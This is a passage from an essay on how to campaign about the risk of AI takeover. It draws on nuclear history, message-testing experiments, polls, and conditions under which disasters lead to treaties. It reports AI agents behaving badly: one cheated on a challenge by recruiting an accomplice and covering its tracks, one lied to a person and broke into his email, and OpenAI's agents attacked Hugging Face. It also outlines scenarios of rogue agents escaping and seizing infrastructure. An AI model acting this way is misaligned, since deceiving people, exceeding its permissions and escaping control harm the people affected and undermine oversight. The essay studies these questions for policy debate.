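A stronger reply is to accept all of this and question the final step. The Claude agent chose terrible methods, but it was using them to complete a challenge that people had given it. A contractor who bribes a building inspector is dangerous too, and societies deal with such people through audits, locks and penalties. A takeover would require a system that kept an aim of its own for months, concealed it from every evaluator and coordinated with its copies. The Claude agent did create an accomplice, but only to complete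 the challenge, and people found out what it had done. Its developer can use the episode to train the next model better. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI by fairly ordinary means is easiest to defend in this form.

People who believe in this danger answer that a system able to hide its aims would pass the tests. That is true, but it is then hard to say what evidence would reassure them, and an audience may reasonably ask. Campaigners should be ready to answer, for example by saying that they would worry less if independent teams could reliably find hidden aims that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

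At a public event, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, raised another objection with Nate Soares of MIRI, which was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting what people want. This weakens the old worry that a machine will take its instructions too literally, but it doesn't remove the problem of motive. As Hinton points out, "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. The Claude agent covered its tracks, so it seems to have understood that the maintainer would object.

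There is good evidence that training rewards models for high scores and that capable models sometimes cheat to get them, but an AI takeover is a forecast. Campaigners who present both with equal confidence make it easy for sceptics to discredit the well-supported claims.

### What changes when people hear the warning

Many critics instead complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

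Hoes and Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Of the participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. Some read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

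The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in June. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and did not reappear among the 4,800 people in the June experiment. Every group in June thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

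This is good evidence against the claim that frightened readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the complaint is also about lawmakers, who have time for only a few bills, and an experiment with headlines can't show which problems lawmakers neglect. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

Longer warnings change minds too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read a packet of articles. Most read neutral explanations that described AI either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in plainer words. The choice of language made little or no difference to their views on loss of control, jobs or safety testing. A separate group of 97 read about catastrophic risks, including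 a prediction that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", and their views shifted substantially.

Campaigners can therefore probably avoid phrases like "the AI wants" with very little loss, although the experiment tested such language only in neutral texts. The experiment also cannot show how much the nuclear comparison contributed, because no participant read the same warning without it.

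At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares co-wrote the study, so the results are mainly evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade than people who already know the arguments.

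### From belief to action

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging result for anyone who wants to campaign on extinction. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, to find the ones most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups.

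The method ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages may still have had some effect. With only three messages per theme, one bad line can greatly lower a theme's result, as a line about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme. The test also took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction front-page news.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. They add a comparison with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. Its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but AI campaigners have no such memories to appeal to.

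The results fit together if a warning can change what people believe without changing what they do. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful. Many people evidently hold both opinions without changing their behaviour.

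More personal stories might help. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about how a future event might affect their own lives, while an AI system suggested details. The 1,007 participants in one experiment considered cuts to science funding, and the 894 in another considered a cyberattack on satellites. Writing their own story made the problem feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment was about AI risk, and the gap in support suggests that making a danger feel closer does not reliably change what people want done about it.

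### Misuse, gradual loss and takeover

A campaign can tell at least three stories about how advanced AI goes wrong, and they lead listeners towards different rules.

| Framing | What goes wrong | What listeners must accept | What it leads them to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People use AI to attack others | AI makes dangerous people more capable | Safeguards and control over who gets the best models |
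| Gradual loss | People hand over decisions until they can't take them back | Many convenient choices can add up to dependence | Rules about which decisions humans must keep |
| Takeover | AI systems pursue their own ends and nobody can stop them | A system can have aims nobody chose | Limits on building more capable AI |

Misuse is the easiest AI danger to believe in. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 52 per cent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents, while 33 per cent were more worried about the agents. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. But the risk of misuse is a weak argument for a pause, because a government can conclude that its own side, which it considers good,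 should have the most powerful AI.

In the gradual scenario, AI could cause harm without rebelling and without anyone intending it. A bank might let AI approve its loans, then let AI audit the approvals, and eventually employ nobody who could do either job. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight and harvests fail far from any explosion. The paper describes AI as a similarly complex and uncertain disruption to global systems, which has already begun with disinformation, polarisation and fake media.

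This comparison is useful because it draws attention to damage that spreads from one system to another. But its examples are mostly things people do with AI, and a campaigner would still have to explain how they could end in permanent loss of control. A slow danger also makes a halt seem less necessary, since listeners may expect to notice the damage and correct it in time. None of the message tests described above included this story.

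Of the three concerns, only takeover leads directly to limits on capability, but it also requires listeners to accept the most. Trippenbach and colleagues would rather build support through concerns about jobs and children, then use that support to win stronger rules on AI generally. This plan has the same weakness as relying on voters who oppose data centres. A law that keeps chatbots from befriending children may satisfy the parents who asked for it without limiting the next training run.

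The people most worried about takeover may also become concentrated on one side of politics. Since 2023, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity has risen from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Campaigners who want conservative votes could start with misuse, then explain why safeguards against bad people wouldn't be enough if the system itself could not be controlled.

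### A danger that rivals share

Warnings about an AI takeover have one diplomatic advantage over any argument the nuclear movement could make. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared the other's bombs but valued their own. An uncontrolled AI would not be anyone's weapon, and Browne bases the case for a worldwide ban on this point.

How far this goes depends on what each government believes. Let W be the gain it expects from building superintelligence first and controlling it, L the loss if it can't control it, and q the chance that it can't. If both sides have agreed to stop, and a joint halt counts as zero, then breaking the agreement is worth:

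(1 − q)W − qL

This is positive whenever q is less than W ÷ (W + L). Suppose W is 10 and L is 40, so the limit is 20 per cent. A government that puts q, the chance of losing control, at 5 per cent expects to gain 7.5 by cheating. One that puts it at 30 per cent expects to lose 5, and would keep to the agreement even without monitoring. For a nuclear weapon, q was close to zero, because a bomb stayed where its owner put it.

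The shared danger supports a joint halt, but it gives a country much less reason to stop alone. If its rival is certain to build superintelligence anyway, the country's own restraint removes none of the risk, and it may decide to go first in the hope of being more careful.

Both governments also have to believe that q is high. If only one does, the other will still be tempted to cheat. Campaigners could ask American and Chinese scientists to test the same models for signs of deception and publish the results together. Results that both governments' advisers trust would do more to make an agreement hold than another statement signed in California.

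### Talking governments into a race

A warning about AI's power can also encourage people to develop it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter, which also recommended looking into the weapon, helped start the American programme. Szilard later petitioned against the bomb's use.

CISAC makes the related point that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the Cold War arms race. If officials believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world for good, they will see second place as defeat and no safety measure as worth a month's delay. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a similar claim that the existential risk framing used by wealthy countries intensifies investment in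 the digital economy.

It is hard to tell how strong this effect is. The commission that told Congress to launch a Manhattan Project for AI wanted to beat China, and might have given the same advice if nobody had warned about extinction. Still, some warnings are easy to misuse. Christiano wants companies to pause their work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets, partly because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while the companies were building it. An official who ignored the call to pause could take this as a reason for tighter security and faster research.

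Campaigners have to mention AI's power, since a feeble system would be easy to control, but they can choose what to stress. "Superintelligence would give its owner control of the world" is a reason for a government to try to become that owner, while "nobody knows how to control superintelligence, including the company that builds it" offers it no advantage to pursue. A campaign could test this by showing each sentence to a separate group of defence officials or congressional staff and asking whether the government should speed up AI development.

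### How the message goes wrong

A takeover story easily sounds like a film. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) retells Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of rogue agents takes over the company that made it, escapes as billions of copies, seizes the internet's infrastructure and overthrows the US government. Each step may follow from the last, but a newcomer notices the ending first and thinks of *The Terminator*. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that science fiction stories distract the public from what the technology can currently do. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that even Hoes, whose research found that extinction warnings did not distract people, called those warnings "sci-fi doom" on social media.

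Speakers can start with a real event and stop before the listener has to imagine a war. A speaker could say, "Companies train AI to get high scores. In one test, an AI agent lied to a person and broke into his email to finish its task. The companies are building much more capable agents, and they don't yet know how to make sure those agents do what we mean." Listeners can check all of this, and anyone who wants to hear about AI takeover will ask.

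A campaign that gives a date can look wrong even when the forecast behind it is careful. If Christiano is right that the risk of a takeover over the next year is about 10 per cent, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the year will end without one, and a campaign that had told people "we have 12 months" would then look foolish. People also quickly drop his conditions when they retell the forecast. The subheading of Wells's article says that AI "will probably kill most of us", but in the opening remarks the article quotes, Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die if a takeover happened.

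A warning without a date loses some urgency. A speaker can keep that urgency by naming an event instead, such as AI doing most of the work of designing its successor, and saying that the rules have to be in place before then. People can watch for the event, and the warning still holds if the event comes later than expected.

The other common failure is to frighten people without giving them anything they can do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's main request is for AI companies to stop their work on algorithms "right now". Hardly anyone in a lecture audience can do that. The nuclear freeze campaign got its proposal onto ballots, so a person who had just heard a terrifying talk about missiles could vote for a freeze in November.

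The polls suggest that an AI audience would more readily agree to push for safety standards or a slowdown than for a halt. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. A speaker who has just explained loss of control could therefore hand out the name of the local representative, the number of a bill on independent testing and the date of the vote. The speaker could also ask those who want a full halt to stay behind and help organise for one.

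## Arguing for limits before any catastrophe

After Hiroshima, nuclear campaigners didn't have to persuade anyone that one bomb could destroy a city. AI campaigners have no comparable event to point to, and some expect governments to do nothing until one occurs. Nuclear history supports that expectation less than it seems to.

### What Hiroshima gave the campaigners

Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, and nobody could dispute the cause because President Truman announced within a day that the United States had dropped one. *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* points out that the Cold War therefore began without any confusion about the weapon's power. It recalls one of the best-known images of the bombing, the shadow of a person who had been sitting on stone steps.

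Survivors could describe burns and radiation sickness to people who would never follow an argument about deterrence. In August 1946 *The New Yorker* devoted a whole issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors. Survivors were still campaigning in 2024, when their organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

In July 2026, Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, used the history of nuclear weapons to argue for international rules on AI in an essay for Chatham House's magazine, *Britain’s place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026). The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026) quotes her as saying that agreement on nuclear weapons came only after the world had seen their power at Hiroshima and asked what would happen if they "fell into the wrong hands". The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global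 rules* reports her conclusion that governments must act without waiting for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima". Cooper was asking for rules early enough to avoid such an event, though the headline could be mistaken for a prediction of one.

Cooper has the order of events right, but the agreements came long after the bombing. The Baruch Plan failed within 18 months of the bombing, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963. Governments have also agreed to some nuclear limits before any harm occurred. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed them there.

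### Protest without a second Hiroshima

The biggest protests against nuclear weapons came years after Hiroshima, when people learned of a new danger. This suggests that the bombing alone was not enough to create a mass movement.

Even in Japan, the mass movement against nuclear weapons began with fallout from a test. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against the bomb, and Gensuikyo, a national anti-nuclear organization, grew out of that campaign. Nihon Hidankyo, the national organization of atomic bomb survivors, was founded only in 1956. Part of the delay came from the American occupation authorities, who had restricted what the Japanese press could print about the bombings. But Americans and Britons had been free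 to read about Hiroshima since 1945, and their mass movements also began with fallout.

The protesters of the 1980s were responding to new missiles and to officials who talked about surviving a nuclear war, not to a disaster. Hiroshima helped them imagine what the missiles would do, but it can't explain why they marched in 1982 rather than 1972. New Kontinent's *We need a new peace movement to prevent nuclear war* observes that 79 years after the bombings, most people rarely think about nuclear weapons, although the evidence of what the weapons do is as strong as ever.

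Europeans restricted GM crops although the crops had caused no disaster. AI campaigners may also be able to find an occasion for protest without a catastrophe, as they briefly did when Jacob Coxon resigned. But they lack a shared picture of the harm, so they have to spend more time explaining what each new event means.

### Whether AI needs a warning shot

People who disagree about warning shots are often disagreeing about different probabilities. Let n be the chance that governments limit dangerous AI without a warning shot. If they don't, let w be the chance that a clear warning shot comes in time, and a the chance that governments then adopt the right limits. The chance that they adopt them in time is:

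n + (1 − n) × w × a

With invented values of 0.1 for n, 0.6 for w and 0.3 for a, this comes to about 26 per cent. Raising only a, to 0.6, would give 42 per cent, and raising only n, to 0.4, would give 51 per cent.

Many people think n is close to zero. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people tend not to act on a risk until something makes it feel real. For example, its author knew that eating pizza several times a week was unhealthy but stopped only after a blood test. The essay also gives three reasons to doubt that a warning about AI would still unite the public: people get their news from separate sources, advances come too often for any one to stand out, and those who worry about AI worry about very different things.

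The AI researcher David Krueger (2026), in *Warning Shots*, thinks n is much higher. He has watched concern grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people don't understand the situation or aren't paying attention, and that campaigners can use public statements and smaller incidents to change this. Job losses could also create the political will to stop AI. His newest argument is that the usual comparisons mislead because politicians could wait for most disasters to happen before acting, since their own lives weren't at stake. Uncontrolled AI would threaten them too, so he expects them to treat it like a possible war once they understand this.

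Krueger's best example is that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, but they responded by building the bomb. He adds that after the war both superpowers at least claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. Those disagreements helped sink the Baruch Plan. His example shows that leaders can take a danger seriously in advance, but not that they will respond with restraint.

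A reader of Krueger's post replied that most people's beliefs on such subjects are emotional, so a warning has to be visceral but need not be real. The reader suggested detailed scenarios, films and a video game. The film *The Day After* did something like this for nuclear war.

There is just as much disagreement about whether warning shots will happen. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that faulty AI could guarantee them. It is named after a video game player who charged into battle before his team was ready, and a badly flawed AI might likewise attack too early and fail. *Preparing for a warning shot* also finds it less plausible than it once was that AI would go straight from seeming fine to defeating humanity. Today's models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, which makes a visible failure more likely.

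*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say the answer was better AI for fighting pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say a smarter model would have refused.

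Both arguments can be right. Weaker systems may well cause alarming incidents, so some kind of warning is likely, but those incidents may provide little evidence about whether anyone can control a much more capable system. Campaigners should therefore expect several ambiguous events rather than one that settles the matter.

### When a disaster leads to a treaty

Past shocks were more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions were in place:

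1. An existing institution had the expertise and trust to bring governments together.
2. The cause was clear.
3. The harm crossed borders.
4. The main governments had compatible interests.
5. Somebody had a workable solution ready.

The accident at Three Mile Island met few of these conditions. On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. The United States tightened its safety rules, and the nuclear industry created a body to inspect its own plants. Other governments studied the accident but did not negotiate a treaty, because it had not harmed their citizens and the United States could fix the problem itself.

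The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. No treaty then required a country to warn its neighbours. The IAEA already had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and the other on helping the countries affected.

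The ozone hole led to much stronger rules. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought regulation for a decade. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty that set no limits on CFCs, and two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol added limits in 1987, and governments later tightened them. By then the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes, so it had switched from opposing regulation to supporting it.

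| Event | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Compatible interests | Ready solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Baruch Plan failed |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Little reason to cooperate | For the US only | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding limits |

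The conditions are a useful checklist, not a formula, because they overlap and come from a few famous cases. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

The Chernobyl conventions also required little of governments, which promised to report accidents and help each other but did not agree to close any reactors. The conventions are therefore a good precedent for a treaty on reporting AI incidents, but a weak one for a pause. The Montreal Protocol did restrict a profitable product, but AI companies have no substitute for frontier AI that would earn them as much.

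The ozone case is more encouraging about how much proof is needed. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still confirming what had caused the ozone hole, so campaigners don't need to answer every question about a cause before asking for limits.

COVID-19 shows that a disaster may not lead to limits when its cause is disputed. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that experts could not agree whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Even a small chance of a leak might have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments on viruses, but in August 2025 such work was still largely unrestricted around the world. Governments did adopt a pandemic agreement that year, after more than three years of talks and without the United States.

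### A shock that sped up a race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It harmed nobody, and an American admiral called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Americans already knew that the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August. Sputnik made them see that a rocket that could carry a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

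Congress responded to Sputnik by spending more. It passed the National Defense Education Act less than a year later, and by 1959 it had tripled the National Science Foundation's annual budget from its pre-Sputnik level. *Warning shots* admits that this example is awkward for anyone hoping that a shock will slow AI down, because Sputnik prompted the United States to speed up.

Sputnik and Chernobyl had different effects partly because Sputnik looked like a Soviet victory, while Chernobyl harmed Soviet citizens along with their neighbours. An AI event that makes one country look powerful will probably encourage its rivals to catch up, even if it also frightens them. The shock most likely to produce restraint is one in which a developer plainly loses control of its own system.

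### Two events from 2026

Two events from 2026 show how hard it is for an AI incident to meet the five conditions. The first is the strike on a school in Minab during the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children. *Warning shots* gives a total of 175 dead.

AI's part in the strike is disputed. The American military was using Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Dario Amodei said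 in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

The second event is the attack on Hugging Face and other companies by OpenAI's own agents, which OpenAI disclosed in July. AI's role is much clearer here because the developer admitted it, but people can still disagree about what the attack proves. Two employees had already warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, so a sceptic can blame careless management. A campaigner can reply that such carelessness is what would let a more capable system escape. Krueger has objected that OpenAI seems to rely heavily on AI in its investigations, which could cast doubt on the findings.

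| Condition | Minab school strike | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Partly, through UN talks on autonomous weapons | Partly, through national testing bodies |
| Clear cause | No | Mostly |
| Cross-border harm | Yes, but the attacker did not share it | Little apparent harm to the public |
| Compatible interests | No, the countries were at war | No |
| Ready solution | Partly, as human control is hard to define | Partly, as several bills existed but no treaty |

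Neither event meets enough of the conditions to make a treaty likely. Minab caused far more suffering than the other event, but it is poor evidence for loss of control because it may have resulted mainly from outdated intelligence and human haste. A campaign for meaningful human control over weapons could cite Minab more honestly than a campaign against superintelligence.

The Hugging Face attack is much closer to what pause campaigners fear, and it did get politicians' attention. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 30 July that British politicians increasingly thought it should. But the attack came during a dispute between the great powers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing arguing that week about whose models other countries should use. On 17 July President Xi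 Jinping had called for "a symphony of international cooperation" on AI, to be organised through a new Chinese-backed body that many see as a rival to American efforts. The world could end up with two institutions, neither trusted by both powers.

### Concern has grown without a disaster

Americans have become more worried about AI in the past five years. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. For the first time, Pew also found that most adults under 30 were more concerned than excited.

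*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples, because a single survey can mislead. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, whatever the wording. In one, 17 per cent of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

Pew asked its question before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and before Coxon resigned, so neither can explain the increase. There had been no catastrophe that most people blamed on AI. The spread of chatbots, warnings about jobs and plans for data centres were apparently enough to cause the increase.

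The evidence about extinction is harder to interpret. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 39 per cent when YouGov (2024) asked again, and YouGov reported that it rose during 2025. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 73 per cent concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 39 and 73 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, because Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is much weaker than YouGov's "will cause the end". The samples also differ, because Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers, whereas YouGov uses a panel that people choose to join, a method Roser distrusts.

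The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September 2026. Quinnipiac put it at 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. People can worry more about a distant catastrophe without changing their minds about daily life, but campaigners shouldn't assume that every alarming headline will increase their support.

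Other recent polls suggest that many people already want restraint. In October, 64 per cent of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent thought it important for the country to set guardrails.

Democrats and Republicans differ more over how serious AI's risks are than over whether AI concerns them. Pew found 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. A disaster could persuade more Republicans that the risks are very serious, or it could widen the gap if the parties blamed different people for it.

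### Preparing for a shock

The most useful preparation is to have a demand ready before anything happens. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US explains why ChatGPT persuaded her so quickly. She had spent years working out what different AI abilities would mean, so she recognized the significance of ChatGPT when it appeared. Somebody who had never thought about the subject could see the same chatbot as a clever toy.

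Campaigners can also prepare for the wrong response. The table gives three examples.

| Possible event | Response that would speed up AI | Demand to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon | Build more capable AI to defend against pandemics | Tighter access to dangerous models, and specialised tools for defence |
| An AI agent escapes from its developer | Fix the flaw and carry on | No larger training runs until independent investigators report |
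| A rival country releases a surprisingly capable model | Spend whatever it takes to catch up | Talks on parallel limits and an exchange of data on chips |

Each demand needs supporters outside the campaign. A group that first meets hospital managers or cyber defence officials on the day of an attack will be competing with companies those people already know. Governments could also sign a framework treaty on AI now, as they did on ozone in 1985. It would cover research and incident reports and let members add limits later. The treaty would do little by itself, but negotiators would not have to spend the months after a shock deciding where to meet and who could vote.

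Campaigners should also press for independent investigations. If Anyone Builds It contrasts AI companies with aviation, where every crash leads to an exhaustive inquiry. AI companies often just retrain a model until it misbehaves less. A law could require them to preserve their logs after a serious incident and hand them to investigators. This would help establish the cause before competing explanations took hold. People who doubt the danger could support the law too, because an investigation might prove them right.

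Demonstrations can have some of a disaster's persuasive effect without hurting anyone. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study in which people who disagreed about AI risk looked for evidence that would change their minds. The most important question was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

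Even a shift that small could change what a sceptic supports. In the rough calculation given earlier, a one-year delay had to reduce the risk by more than 0.125 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, even removing all of it would not be enough, but if the risk is 1 per cent, removing just over an eighth of it would be. A convincing demonstration could therefore persuade some people to support a delay while they still thought catastrophe very unlikely.

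Demonstrations can also fail to persuade people. *If Anyone Builds It* says that people dismissed earlier cases of models lying or trying to escape because the cases were rare and came from contrived tests. Campaigners can make this less likely by agreeing with sceptics beforehand on the test and what result would count.

When an incident happens, a campaign should publish what is known and what is disputed, and correct its account as evidence comes in. Calling Minab an AI massacre would get more attention than describing the dispute, but if investigators then blamed an old map, opponents would quote the campaign's mistake at later hearings. *If Anyone Builds It* recalls that some American officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and used the September 11 attacks, by a largely unrelated group, as their excuse. They succeeded, but inspectors never found the weapons the officials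 had described, and the public became less willing to believe the next warning.

Krueger reports that many people have told him they hope for a warning shot, and calls this "grim". Hoping for one is also a bad plan. A severe pandemic or a long blackout could leave governments too busy to negotiate while AI companies kept working. A campaigner who seemed pleased by deaths would deservedly lose the trust of the victims' families, whose support would matter most. Anyone who believes a disaster is coming should report the weakness that could cause it, even if fixing it deprives the campaign of its most persuasive example.
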